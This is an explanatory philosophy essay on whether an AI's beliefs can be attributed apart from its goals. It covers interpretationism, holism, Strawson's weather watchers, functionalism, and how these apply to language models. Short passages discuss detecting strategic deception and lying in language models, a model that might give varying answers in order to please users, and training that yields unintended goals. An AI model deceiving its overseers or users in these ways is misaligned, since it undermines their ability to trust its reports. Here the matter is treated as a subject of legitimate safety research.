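# Whether beliefs can be attributed to an AI independently of its goals

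## The question and the terms it uses

People explain what others do by attributing both beliefs and desires to them. A woman carries an umbrella because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry, and the explanation fails if either half is missing. People now explain the behaviour of AI systems in the same way, especially that of large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, make decisions for their users. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a programmer who says that Google's model Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using one software tool when he is using another, and who then corrects his prompt. His remark mentions only a belief, but it makes sense because he assumes the model is trying to help him with his code.

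An observer often does not know an AI's goal in advance. Suppose that a hospital runs a medical assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads a patient's notes and can either order a test for a certain disease or send the patient home. It sends the patient home. It may think the disease is unlikely. Or it may think the disease is quite likely but give more weight to the burdens of testing, such as the needle, the wait and the bill. An observer who sees only that the assistant ordered no test cannot tell which explanation is right. Many intermediate explanations also fit, in which the assistant thinks the disease moderately likely and is moderately averse to testing.

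The case adapts one from *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026), in which a medical agent fails to ask follow-up questions, either because it is overconfident about the diagnosis or because it gives weight to the burden they would place on the user. The difference matters to a developer because improving the assistant's medical judgement should help if it underrates the disease, but not if it gives too much weight to the patient's inconvenience.

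Asking the assistant how likely it thinks the disease is may not reveal what it believes. Yamin and colleagues point out that the number it gives may be just more text, with no connection to whatever produced the decision. Answering is also something the assistant does, so its goals may shape the answer just as they may have shaped the decision about the test.

### Beliefs, desires and the rule that joins them

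A belief is a state that represents how things are. Philosophers generally use the word for the attitude of taking something to be true, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). A belief in this sense need not involve reflection or doubt. Nearly everyone believes that they have a head, for example, though hardly anyone is thinking about it. So the assistant could believe that the disease is unlikely without saying so in its written reasoning.

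Many beliefs come in degrees. A credence is the degree to which someone believes a thing, on a scale from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). One standard way of fixing the number is by bets. Someone who thinks it three times as likely that a restaurant is open as that it is closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed, and that person's credence is 0.75. (The method works only on people who want money, so even this simple measurement of a belief takes a desire for granted.)

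A believer's credence in an outcome can differ from the outcome's real chance. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, imagines a coin biased to land heads 30% of the time and a woman, Mary, who has a credence of 0.5 in heads because she thinks the coin is fair. Similarly, the assistant might have a badly mistaken credence about the disease and report it in good faith. Checking its reported probabilities against the eventual diagnoses would expose the mistake but would not settle whether the assistant's reports matched its credences.

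A belief represents how things are, while a desire represents how they are to be made. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit". If a patient is ill, believing that she is healthy is an error, but wanting her to be healthy involves no such error, because her condition has to change, not the desire.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. The definition refers to belief because a simpler version, on which desiring something is just being disposed to act so as to bring it about, would imply that a woman with a stutter wants to stutter.

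For AI systems, the usual word is "goal", which doesn't imply that the system feels anything. A system's goal may differ from what its training rewarded. Smith and colleagues compare the proposal that a language model's goal is to reduce its training loss, the measure of error that training drives down, with the proposal that every animal aims to maximise its genetic fitness. An animal does aim at this in some abstract sense, but nobody expects it to have fitness in mind.

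Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, combines belief and desire in one calculation. It represents an agent's desires with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Utility in this sense need not measure happiness. Rescorla notes that a person may prefer an outcome because it is fair or honourable, even though it makes them less happy.

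The expected-utility rule then runs as follows. For each action open to the agent, go through the ways the world might be. Multiply the utility of what the action would lead to in each case by the agent's credence that the case is the real one, and add up the results. Choose the action with the highest total. In symbols, the total for an action $a$ is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $s$ runs over the possible states of the world, $P(s)$ is the agent's credence in the state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility to the agent of doing $a$ when $s$ holds. For the medical assistant, the states are that the patient has the disease and that she does not, and the actions are to test and not to test.

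The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* applies the rule of maximizing expected utility to a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her credence in rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered by the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and being dry with her hands free is worth 10. Taking the umbrella keeps her dry and encumbered whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it behind has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. Her credence in rain and her ranking of the three outcomes are the same in both cases. The choice reverses because the sizes of the gaps between the utilities have changed.

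Decision theorists first proposed the rule as an account of how an agent ought to choose, and real agents break it. Yamin and colleagues think it may be too strict a test of whether something has beliefs, since an agent that doesn't exactly maximise any utility function might still usefully be described as having them. Still, the rule gives the standard picture of how beliefs and desires combine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and desires completely determine what she does, though some philosophers dispute this.

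An attribution is an observer's claim, based on some evidence, that a system has a certain belief or desire. Smith and colleagues picture beliefs, desires and actions as a triangle, in which knowing any two often allows a reasonable guess at the third. This works fairly well with animals because observers already know roughly what animals want (food, safety, mates, victory in a fight). A dog that creeps towards an unattended plate presumably believes that there is food on it. It is much less certain which drives language models have, if any. The observer then knows the actions but neither the beliefs nor the desires, as in the case of the missing test.

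### Three senses of "independently"

Can anyone attribute a belief to the medical assistant independently of its goals? This could be any of three questions, depending on what "independently" means, so people who seem to disagree about the answer may be answering different questions.

One question is whether an observer can find out what a system believes without knowing its goals. For example, could a hospital auditor learn how likely the assistant thinks the disease is without knowing how much it wants to avoid burdening patients? The answer may well depend on the auditor's evidence, which could be a log of past decisions or the activity inside the network.

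Another question, about *existence*, is whether a system could have beliefs but no goals. For example, could a diagnostic program believe that a disease is unlikely without wanting anything, even the patient's recovery? This question is about what is possible, and it would have an answer even if no observer could tell such a program from one with goals.

The philosopher David Lewis (1974) drew a closely related distinction in *Radical interpretation*. As Elliott describes the problem in *Radical Misinterpretation*, the task is to determine the beliefs and desires of a man called Karl with no direct access to the facts about his mental life. Lewis was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", that is, how the physical facts about Karl make it the case that he believes one thing and wants another. He denied that he was asking how anyone could find these things out. Whether belief is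 possible without goals is a question of the first kind, since it depends on what having a belief consists in.

A system's inability to act does not settle the existence question, because the system might still have desires. Galen Strawson, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines creatures that have no disposition to act but can feel pleasure and displeasure. He holds that they would seem to desire the things that would please them. On the theory that desires are dispositions to act, such creatures would have no desires. A diagnostic program that only prints a probability is therefore a controversial example of belief without goals.

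The last question, about *commitment*, is whether an observer can attribute a belief while leaving the goals unspecified. For example, if a doctor says "the assistant thinks the disease unlikely, whatever its goals are", is that a complete and meaningful claim? Yamin and colleagues take a roughly similar approach when they test whether the probabilities that a language model reports could be the beliefs behind its decisions. They do not assume any particular utility function for the model, but they do assume that it has one, which depends on the action taken and the state of the world. An observer can therefore leave open which goals a system has while still insisting that it has some.

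The answers to these questions can therefore differ. Even if nothing could have beliefs without having some goals, an observer might still discover a system's beliefs without learning its goals. Similarly, everything that has a shape also has a size, but a photograph with nothing in it to give the scale can still show that a box is a cube. And even if belief without goals is possible, the assistant in the hospital may have goals. If the auditor has only the assistant's decisions to work from, it does not help him that some other system could have beliefs without goals.

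The questions about finding out and commitment can have different answers. A detective may need to establish a suspect's motive to work out what the suspect knew, and then testify only about that knowledge. Likewise, the auditor might have to learn how much the assistant minds testing before he can say anything about its credence, but his statement need not mention testing's burdens. The detective's case is a reason to think that a belief can sometimes be attributed without specifying goals even when it can't be discovered without knowing them. The reverse is not possible, because an observer who can discover a belief without knowing the goals can already attribute it without specifying them.

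### Why the question matters in practice

Some proposals for making AI safe depend on finding out what a system believes. Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to get a system to report what it knows even where its overseers cannot check the answer. If lying means stating something one believes to be false, a lie detector for language models also requires a way to establish what a model believes. These proposals seem to assume that an overseer can identify a system's beliefs separately, before working out its goals. Smith and colleagues argue that labelling even one example of strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in another in order to accomplish some outcome, requires claims about both the model's beliefs and its goals. They consider such claims difficult to establish at best, and think the evidence may not settle them at all for current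 language models. For example, a doctor who wonders whether the assistant is lying when it calls the disease unlikely would need to know its credence, but her only evidence may be what it told her and the test it did not order.

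## Why interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together

Interpretationism is the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that the best rationalising interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. An interpretation rationalises behaviour if it makes the behaviour sensible given what the system believes and wants. Suppose a hospital auditor had the best possible interpretation of everything an AI medical assistant does. According to interpretationists, he would then know what the assistant believes about a disease, because to have a belief is just to be attributed it by the best interpretation. He would also know what the assistant wants, because interpretationists hold that no interpretation could attribute beliefs without also attributing desires.

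The best-known versions of the view come from the American philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. They disagree about what evidence an interpreter has and which principles should guide her.

### Three accounts of interpretation

Davidson's "Radical Interpretation" (1973) describes an interpreter who has to make sense of a wholly unfamiliar language without knowing what its speakers believe. She does know which sentences they hold true, and when. For example, Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him. That evidence doesn't settle the meaning, because Kurt holds the sentence true on the basis of both what it means and what he believes about the weather. If he were constantly mistaken about the weather, the sentence could mean that it is snowing. Davidson therefore adds a principle of charity, under which the interpreter chooses meanings that make the speakers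 right, in her own view, as often as is plausible. She ends up with a theory of when each sentence of the language is true, which lets her work out the speakers' beliefs from the sentences they hold true.

Desires hardly appear in this procedure, but the interpreter has to assume one. Kurt might say "Es regnet" as a joke or as a line in a play, so the interpreter can conclude that he holds the sentence true only by assuming that he wants to speak sincerely. In "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974), Davidson compares the way belief and meaning together explain what someone holds true with the way belief and desire together explain a choice. He later used decision theory to separate beliefs from desires.

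Byrne's *Interpretivism* raises a different objection to Davidson's starting point, which is that holding a sentence true is itself an attitude. Since Davidson thinks outward observation must be enough to reveal what people mean, he should start with movements and sounds alone. The hospital auditor is in that position, because he has the sentence the assistant printed, "the disease is unlikely", but still has to establish whether the assistant holds it true.

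Lewis asks how the physical facts about Karl determine his beliefs and desires, and he gives the interpreter all of those facts, including the ones about Karl's brain and his past. Two principles then largely determine which beliefs and desires she should attribute to him. Lewis also calls the first of them charity, but it covers desires as well as beliefs. Under this principle, the interpreter should attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which are roughly the ones she would have had with his evidence and training. This allows for honest mistakes. If everyone Karl ever met told him that the earth is flat, she should conclude that he believes it.

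The rationalisation principle adds that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. (Lewis's remaining principles concern Karl's language.) The interpreter arrives at a whole system of beliefs and desires, and she can do so before she knows what any of Karl's words mean. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* points out that this allows Lewis to apply his account to creatures without language. Davidson, by contrast, thought that only speakers have beliefs.

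Dennett's "Intentional Systems" (1971) starts with a chess-playing computer. An opponent could in principle predict its moves from its physical make-up or its design, but the machine is far too complicated for either method to be much use. The opponent does better to treat it as a rational player that knows the position and wants to win. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, and he sets out its steps in a later essay, "True Believers". Someone taking the stance assumes that the system is rational, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want on the same grounds. They then predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes. Dennett claims that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer.

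Byrne does not count Lewis as an interpretationist. On the view Byrne examines, someone believes exactly what an ideal interpreter would judge that they believe, and Lewis does not rely on an interpreter's judgements. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* counts Lewis as an interpretationist because he shares Davidson's demands for charity and rationality. The broader usage is more convenient here because those demands are what tie beliefs to desires.

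### The argument for holism

Holism is the thesis that an observer can attribute a belief only as part of a whole set of beliefs and desires. The basic argument for it is short:

1. The evidence for a system's beliefs and desires is its behaviour.
2. A belief predicts behaviour only in combination with a desire.
3. A desire predicts behaviour only in combination with a belief.
4. So an observer cannot attribute a belief or a desire on its own.

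So far the argument covers only pairs of one belief and one desire, but a pair is rarely enough to predict what someone will do either. The woman who believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry will take her umbrella only if she also believes that it isn't broken, and only if she doesn't care more about having her hands free. Each belief or desire we add can require us to add others.

If "behaviour" means only what the system does, the first premise is false of all three interpreters. Kurt's interpreter looks at the weather as well as at Kurt. Dennett's considers what the chess computer has had the chance to learn, and Lewis's may look inside Karl's head. The developers of a language model can also inspect its internal activity. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that the tools for doing this have difficulties in standard cases and that behavioural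 evidence remains necessary. Even if that is right, it applies to current tools. The premise is closest to true for an auditor with black-box access, who sees only his inputs and the assistant's outputs.

The second premise has exceptions. A man who thinks he is alone jumps when someone speaks behind him, and an observer can explain the jump without considering what he wants. Byrne also allows an interpreter to use sweating, blinking and reddening of the ears, if ordinary people would treat them as evidence. Someone who can only question a language model has few such signs to use, because its answers are text and a goal could shape any of them. The premise therefore seems more likely to hold for the medical assistant than for a person.

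The third premise may also have exceptions (a hungry baby cries without believing that crying will bring milk), but they do not matter much here, because whether beliefs can be found without desires depends only on the first two premises.

Even if the premises are true, they do not show that an observer must know *which* desire a system has. Suppose a man in a burning building runs to the door on the left. He may want to save himself, fetch help or photograph the fire from the street. All three require him to get outside, so an observer can conclude, without deciding between them, that he believes the door leads outside. She does have to rule out some desires, because if he wanted to die in the fire, running to that door would suggest that he thinks it leads further in.

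So the argument requires the observer to assume that the man has some desire from a suitable range, and the narrower the range, the more she learns about his belief. For the medical assistant, the range includes both indifference to the burdens of testing and a strong aversion to them, so it is too wide to settle whether the assistant thinks the disease is likely.

The argument is also about evidence, so it does not show that beliefs are by nature tied to desires. An astronomer may be able to detect a distant planet only by the wobble it causes in its star, but there can still be planets without stars. Similarly, observers might be able to detect beliefs only through the actions that beliefs and desires produce together, even if some systems had beliefs and no desires. Ruling this out requires interpretationism as a further premise. If having a belief is just a matter of being attributed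 it by the best rationalising interpretation, and every such interpretation also attributes desires, then nothing can have beliefs without desires. Someone who rejects interpretationism can accept the argument about evidence and still think that belief without desire is possible.

### What a system ought to believe and what it ought to want

Lewis's and Dennett's principles let an interpreter attribute many beliefs to a creature before it has made any choice. If a woman is standing in a downpour with her eyes open, an interpreter can say that she believes it is raining without waiting to see whether she puts up an umbrella, because anyone in her position ought to believe it. Similarly, if the notes in front of the medical assistant record a positive blood test, an interpreter should begin by supposing that it believes the test was positive. The interpreter may also ask how likely a competent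 reader of those notes would think the disease is. If such a reader would think it very likely and the assistant still sends the patient home, the interpreter has some reason to explain the decision by the assistant's concern about the burdens of testing. But this reason is only as good as the assumption that the assistant reads notes competently, and whether it does is one of the things its developer wants to find out.

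Goals enter into Dennett's version of the principle because he tells the interpreter to attribute beliefs in truths that the system's experience has made available and that are relevant to its interests. A chess computer, for example, need not have beliefs about the colour of the table. However, a system's interests seem mainly to determine which subjects it has beliefs about, while its experience determines what it believes about them. A program that plays to lose has to follow the position as closely as one that plays to win. An interpreter can therefore often work out a system's beliefs with only a rough or even wrong idea of its interests.

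It is harder to say what an AI ought to want. Dennett's interpreter can assume that an animal wants food, comfort and survival. Lewis's interpreter can ask what she would want in Karl's place, since Karl is a human with a human upbringing. Neither method helps much with a language model, which has no body to feed. The closest thing it had to an upbringing was being trained to predict text and then rewarded for some of its answers. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* raises a similar problem about lions. Their interests differ from ours, and a correct interpretation of a lion has to fit the lion's interests, regardless of what the interpreter cares about.

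An interpreter can make a first guess at a system's goals from the purpose it was built for. A chess computer should want to win, and a medical assistant should perhaps want its patients to get well. But training may have produced goals the developers didn't intend, which is often what worries people about an AI's goals. An interpreter who starts from the intended goal will give it up only if the system's behaviour forces her to.

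Attributing beliefs to the assistant is also difficult. The notes in its prompt are a little like the scene in front of Karl's eyes, but its training text includes fiction, mistakes and people contradicting each other, so it isn't obvious what the assistant ought to believe on the basis of that text. Charity is therefore probably a better guide to what the assistant believes about the contents of the patient's notes than to its general medical opinions.

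### Indeterminacy and other objections

W. V. Quine, whose work influenced Davidson's, raised the best-known difficulty in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She could translate the word as "rabbit" or as "undetached rabbit part", and Quine argued that she could make either choice fit everything the speakers are disposed to say by adjusting the rest of her translation. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Byrne explains that this conclusion also requires assuming that only dispositions to behave could settle what words mean.

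According to Wilder, in *Do LLMs have beliefs*, an observer can rationalise any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. For example, an AI medical assistant that doesn't recommend a blood test might want to harm the patient and believe that blood tests cure people. Wilder concludes that attributions are useless without some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe in the circumstances. The principle of charity provides such a standard, and it rules out the sinister explanation for being so odd. This is reasonable for a human doctor but less reassuring for an AI, since nobody knows how odd its goals may be.

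Davidson and Dennett both accept that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what someone believes. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures without disagreeing about anything. The comparison may fit "gavagai", but it doesn't obviously fit the medical assistant. If testing became free, quick and painless, an assistant that had skipped the test only to spare the patient would start ordering it, while one that thought the disease almost impossible might still not. The two explanations predict different behavior, so they are not two ways of stating the same facts. Two interpretations would be like the two scales only if they agreed about every choice the assistant could face.

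Others think indeterminacy is a more serious problem. In Imperfect Cognitions' *The nature of representation interview* (2015), a philosopher who did his graduate work on Lewis's approach recalls deciding that it could not accommodate indeterminacy, because the contents of beliefs could then not play the role that theories need them to play. He also concluded that the extra constraints proposed to remove it, including Lewis's own, did not succeed. Lewis had suggested preferring interpretations on which people think about natural properties, the most natural being those that physics discovers. But as *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* explains, people mostly think about things like tea, which physics does not mention.

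Another objection is that something might behave as if it had beliefs without having any. Byrne discusses Christopher Peacocke's example of a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer contains a vast list of what a typical human would do in every situation, so the body behaves just like a person. Peacocke says the body believes nothing. Byrne finds this debatable, but he thinks an interpretationist could agree with Peacocke by letting the interpreter know any facts about a system's insides that would rule out its having beliefs. The interpreter couldn't be told whether there are thinking Martians behind the computer, because she is supposed to discover who thinks. Byrne therefore leaves out the Martians and imagines the computer shrunk to fit inside the skull, which he thinks should make no difference to whether the body has beliefs.

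Some versions of interpretationism also risk circularity. If what Karl believes depends on how an interpreter would find it useful to describe him, then it depends on her beliefs and interests, which depend on another interpreter, and so on. The philosopher Robert Williams thinks this would defeat Dennett's view as an account of what belief is, and reads Dennett as describing only the practice of attribution. Byrne avoids the problem by formulating interpretationism as the claim that someone's beliefs always match an ideal interpreter's judgements, without claiming that the beliefs consist in those judgements. Lewis doesn't have this problem, because on his account which interpretation is best doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks of it.

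### Interpreting language models

If a person wrote what a language model writes, readers would assume that the writer wanted to give a cooperative answer and believed that these words expressed one. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, uses this to ask whether the same is true of the models and, if so, which beliefs and desires they have. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take up the question in "What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide" (2025). According to Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind*, Goldstein and Lederman's test is whether a theory that attributes beliefs and desires to a model does best on a combination of predictive accuracy, precision and tractability. Tractability presumably means that people can work out what the theory predicts.

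The test applies to the choice of goals as well as to whether to attribute any. The proposal that the medical assistant wants to reduce its training loss might be hard to refute, but it barely helps an auditor predict whether the assistant will order a blood test. If the auditor instead supposes that the assistant wants to help the patient, he can make a definite prediction as soon as he adds a belief about the disease. An interpretationist can therefore prefer one goal for its tractability even when its rivals are equally consistent with the behaviour. A critic of interpretationism will say that being easy to use is no reason to think an attribution true.

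Goldstein defends the approach in a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr by comparing psychology with geology. On his view, tectonic plates exist if and only if the best geological theory includes them, and nobody concludes that they are merely "as if" objects. He argues that whether a system has beliefs and desires likewise depends on whether the theory that best explains its behaviour includes them, and that the system doesn't need structured internal representations to have them. He adds that each conversation with a model is its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires, and that it is a mistake to look for one set for the whole model. This explains some apparent contradictions, since two conversations can disagree about a disease just as two doctors can. But it leaves the interpreter with less evidence about each agent, unless she can assume that conversations that begin the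 same way share their beliefs and goals.

Rival accounts also explain a model's behavior by beliefs and desires, but deny that the model itself has them. On one view that Berger and Dung describe, a model plays a character as an actor plays Hamlet, and the beliefs belong to the character. *Fictionalism about Personas* agrees that ordinary psychology effectively predicts what language models do, but holds that the characters are fictional. Successful prediction alone doesn't decide between these accounts and Goldstein's. The rival accounts still attribute beliefs and desires together, because beliefs alone would explain Hamlet's actions no better than they would a real prince's.

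In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) give a more specific argument that models have attitudes. They first defend the opposing idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press. On this view, the model's words have meaning only because people gave meaning to the text it learned from. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare because its author did, even if the copy was made by accident. They argue that sentences nobody has written before can get their meaning from people too, as long as the model inherits both the words and the structure that connects them.

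The idea that a model's names inherit their reference from earlier text doesn't easily explain names the model invents. Suppose a model makes up an island, names it and describes its harbour. No earlier text used that name for that island, so the name can't have inherited its reference. If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, the explanation is simple, because it can intend to talk about the island. In the February 2024 version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald conclude that such cases are evidence of attitudes for anyone who gives interpretationism some credence. In the published abstract, they say more cautiously that interpretationists *may* hold that language models have attitudes and so have a simple solution, and they emphasise that on this view very simple creatures could have attitudes too.

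Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, also link meaning to intention but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that language models cannot plausibly have the right intentions, so the models' outputs have no literal meaning. This disagreement is about whether to attribute attitudes to models at all. Even if the argument from novel names succeeds, it would do little to identify a model's desires, because the model could intend to talk about its island to please a user, finish a story or mislead someone.

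In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers sets aside the question of whether the attitudes are real. He says a system has a *quasi-belief* if its behaviour can be interpreted, on an appropriate scheme, as that of something with the corresponding belief, and he defines *quasi-desire* in the same way. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers is only stipulating how to use a new word. He thinks language models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, even if they are too erratic on some subjects to have any.

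Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, could then be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user. He feels that ELIZA and a language model differ in more than degree. Chalmers could reply that "quasi-" was never meant to mark that difference. For example, the term lets people discuss which file a model thinks it is editing without first settling whether the model thinks.

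Quasi-beliefs explain behaviour only in combination with quasi-desires, just as beliefs do with desires. In Chalmers's example, a model gives a certain solution because it quasi-believes that this would be the most helpful thing to do and quasi-desires to do the most helpful thing it can. The hospital auditor can therefore stop asking whether the assistant really thinks anything, but he still has to decide whether to attribute to it a low quasi-credence in the disease or a strong quasi-desire to spare the patient a needle.

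## Whether something can believe without wanting anything

Suppose the hospital replaces its assistant with a diagnostic program that only prints the probability of a disease. Could this program believe that the disease is unlikely while wanting nothing? Interpretationists have to say no. Anyone who rejects interpretationism needs another way to decide, and it helps to consider imaginary creatures.

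### The weather watchers

Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) describes "weather watchers", creatures that have no disposition to act. They are rooted to the ground, have no limbs or speech, and take a deep interest in the local weather. They feel the wind, notice the clouds and expect rain. Strawson uses "action" to mean overt public behaviour, as Milligan points out in *Whimsical Desires*, so the weather watchers may still do things in their heads, such as working out when a storm will arrive.

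Strawson grants the weather watchers desires as well as beliefs, and uses them to attack the theory that a desire is a disposition to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks the attack succeeds, because people also want many things they believe they can't influence, such as a particular result in a match they are watching. A mother may even want her child to apologise without her prompting, in which case her doing nothing is part of what she wants.

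If the case is coherent, it shows that a creature could have beliefs without being disposed to act on them, but not that a creature could have beliefs without desires. To test that, we would have to remove the creature's desires from the case and ask whether it would still have beliefs.

Strawson ties desire to pleasure and displeasure, but Roughley objects that this generalises from human beings just as much as tying desire to action does. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", beings that feel nothing when the weather changes but still set standards for it and notice whether it meets them. He thinks this is the core of wanting, an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be the case that the sun comes out."

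If we remove the standards too, the creatures would still expect rain when the clouds darken and stop expecting it when the clouds clear, but no weather would be better or worse to them. Roughley doesn't describe this case, but he says that wanting depends on believing and that believing "arguably" doesn't depend on wanting. A creature couldn't want the sun to come out without some idea of what that would be. It is much harder to see why it would need to want anything to expect rain. A loud bang makes people look round whether or not they want to know what caused it, so a creature might also look at the clouds without caring about them.

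Even if these indifferent weather watchers are possible, the printing program might be too different from them to have beliefs. The weather watchers have experiences, and Strawson holds that only beings with experiences have mental properties. He says most people strongly resist crediting mental abilities to a machine that sorts shapes by letting them drop through a round hole and a square hole. He admits that in making experience the test he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". If he is right, a program without experience has no beliefs, however well it predicts diseases, so it can't be an example of belief without desire.

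### Whether a belief has to guide action

Functionalists think that what makes something a belief is its role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. They can use this to argue that the indifferent weather watchers have no beliefs:

1. A state is a belief because of the role it plays in the system that has it.
2. The role that makes a state a belief is guiding action towards what the system wants.
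3. No state can play that role in a system that wants nothing.
4. So a system that wants nothing has no beliefs.

The first premise is plausible because different mental states can have the same content. A woman can believe that it is raining, imagine that it is raining or hope that it is. She represents the same thing in each case, so the difference must lie in something else, most obviously in what the state does. Representationalists can accept this premise too, since they also require a belief to have the right causal role.

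The second premise is the doubtful one. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes a well-known version from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who says that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. He defines desire in terms of belief in the same way. But this definition of belief gives odd results for a program that prints probabilities and wants nothing. Whatever the program prints, it leaves no desire unsatisfied, so on a generous reading it believes everything. On a reading that requires at least one desire, it believes nothing. A functionalist will prefer the second reading, but that reading assumes that every believer wants something, which the argument was supposed to prove.

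An opponent can say that a role other than guiding action is enough for belief. The indifferent weather watchers' expectation of rain arises from evidence and disappears when the evidence changes. It also combines with their other beliefs, so a watcher who expects rain and believes that rain makes the ground wet will expect wet ground. Many philosophers already count these features as part of belief. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Eric Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a cluster of dispositions that people associate with it, only some of which are dispositions to act.

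A functionalist may object that suppositions take part in inference too. A detective who supposes for the sake of argument that the butler is guilty can work out where he must have hidden the knife, without believing any of it. The functionalist says that only her beliefs will lead her to arrest someone. But if she learns that the butler was abroad that night, she can go on supposing that he is guilty, whereas a belief in his guilt ought to weaken. So we can also distinguish belief from supposition by how each should respond to evidence, without referring to action.

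Wimmer (2021) argues that someone can believe something without being disposed to treat it as true in reasoning. This would challenge the view that inference is necessary for belief. But the view that something can believe without wanting anything requires only that responding to evidence and supporting inferences be sufficient for belief.

The third premise depends on whether a belief must actually guide action or only be able to. A map in a drawer can still guide a traveller, and an expectation of rain could guide a weather watcher that acquired legs and a dislike of getting wet. But being able to guide action isn't enough for belief. If it were, an encyclopedia would have beliefs, because its contents *could* guide someone with the right desires. Milligan similarly argues that if a disposition may depend on almost any change in circumstances, then everyone who desires something trivially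 has a disposition to bring it about, because they would do so if they could. The encyclopedia fails a further test that the indifferent weather watchers pass, because its entries don't change when the evidence does.

The functionalist argument therefore doesn't rule out belief without desire. It does show that storing information isn't enough for belief.

### Representation and action in language models

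Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They first draw on several philosophical theories of representation to argue that the models represent the world. One example is a model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained a separate classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the classifier was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

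The model seems to keep track of the board, but it is hard to say what it wants. Its training rewarded it for predicting the next move in a game, regardless of which player was winning. It looks like a good candidate for a system that has beliefs but no desires.

Goldstein and Levinstein wouldn't count a pure predictor as a believer on this evidence. They say that nearly every theory explains belief by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. This is obvious for interpretationism, but even on representationalist views like Jerry Fodor's, a belief has to play the right part in the larger system and generally can't be wholly separated from desires. They are mostly reporting what existing theories require, so their argument won't persuade someone who thinks those theories were designed for animals and are too demanding for a pure predictor.

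They then ask whether language models have stable dispositions to act. Some of their evidence comes from the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. One version of ChatGPT offered more as the proposer if it had already played as the responder. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, are stronger evidence. They break a large task into parts, write a plan, test their code and try again when something fails.

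On the other side, Goldstein and Levinstein note that a user sets a coding agent's goals and that each session starts with no memory of the last. The first point doesn't seem very damaging, since an employee whose manager sets her tasks still wants to finish them. The two consider instability the most serious problem, because if a slight rewording of the prompt makes a model behave quite differently, its behaviour may not promote any one goal. One possible reply is Goldstein's view that each conversation is a separate agent. Another is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the different answers. The changing answers would then be evidence that the model is lying, not that it has no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models do represent the world, but that the evidence is inconclusive on whether they have dispositions to act, and therefore on whether they have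 beliefs and desires.

Frankish is more willing to attribute beliefs. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 questions about the novelist Balzac's wedding. It said that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine (in another trial it said Paris), that he was therefore not in Rome that day, and that Sally, who wanted to see where her favourite author was married, should go to Berdychiv if that author was Balzac. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted these answers without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Attributing millions of other beliefs to it would be just as useful for predicting its answers to other questions.

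But beliefs alone don't explain why a chatbot answers, and Frankish sees no reason to think that it wants to inform or help anyone, since it has no needs that communication would satisfy. He compares it to a chess computer, which gets no enjoyment from winning but whose moves make sense if it wants to play chess. The chatbot, he suggests, wants to play the "chat game", whose players must give replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. On this view, it said "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play and believed that this was a good move. Frankish concludes that chatbots have "an abundance of beliefs" and only one basic desire.

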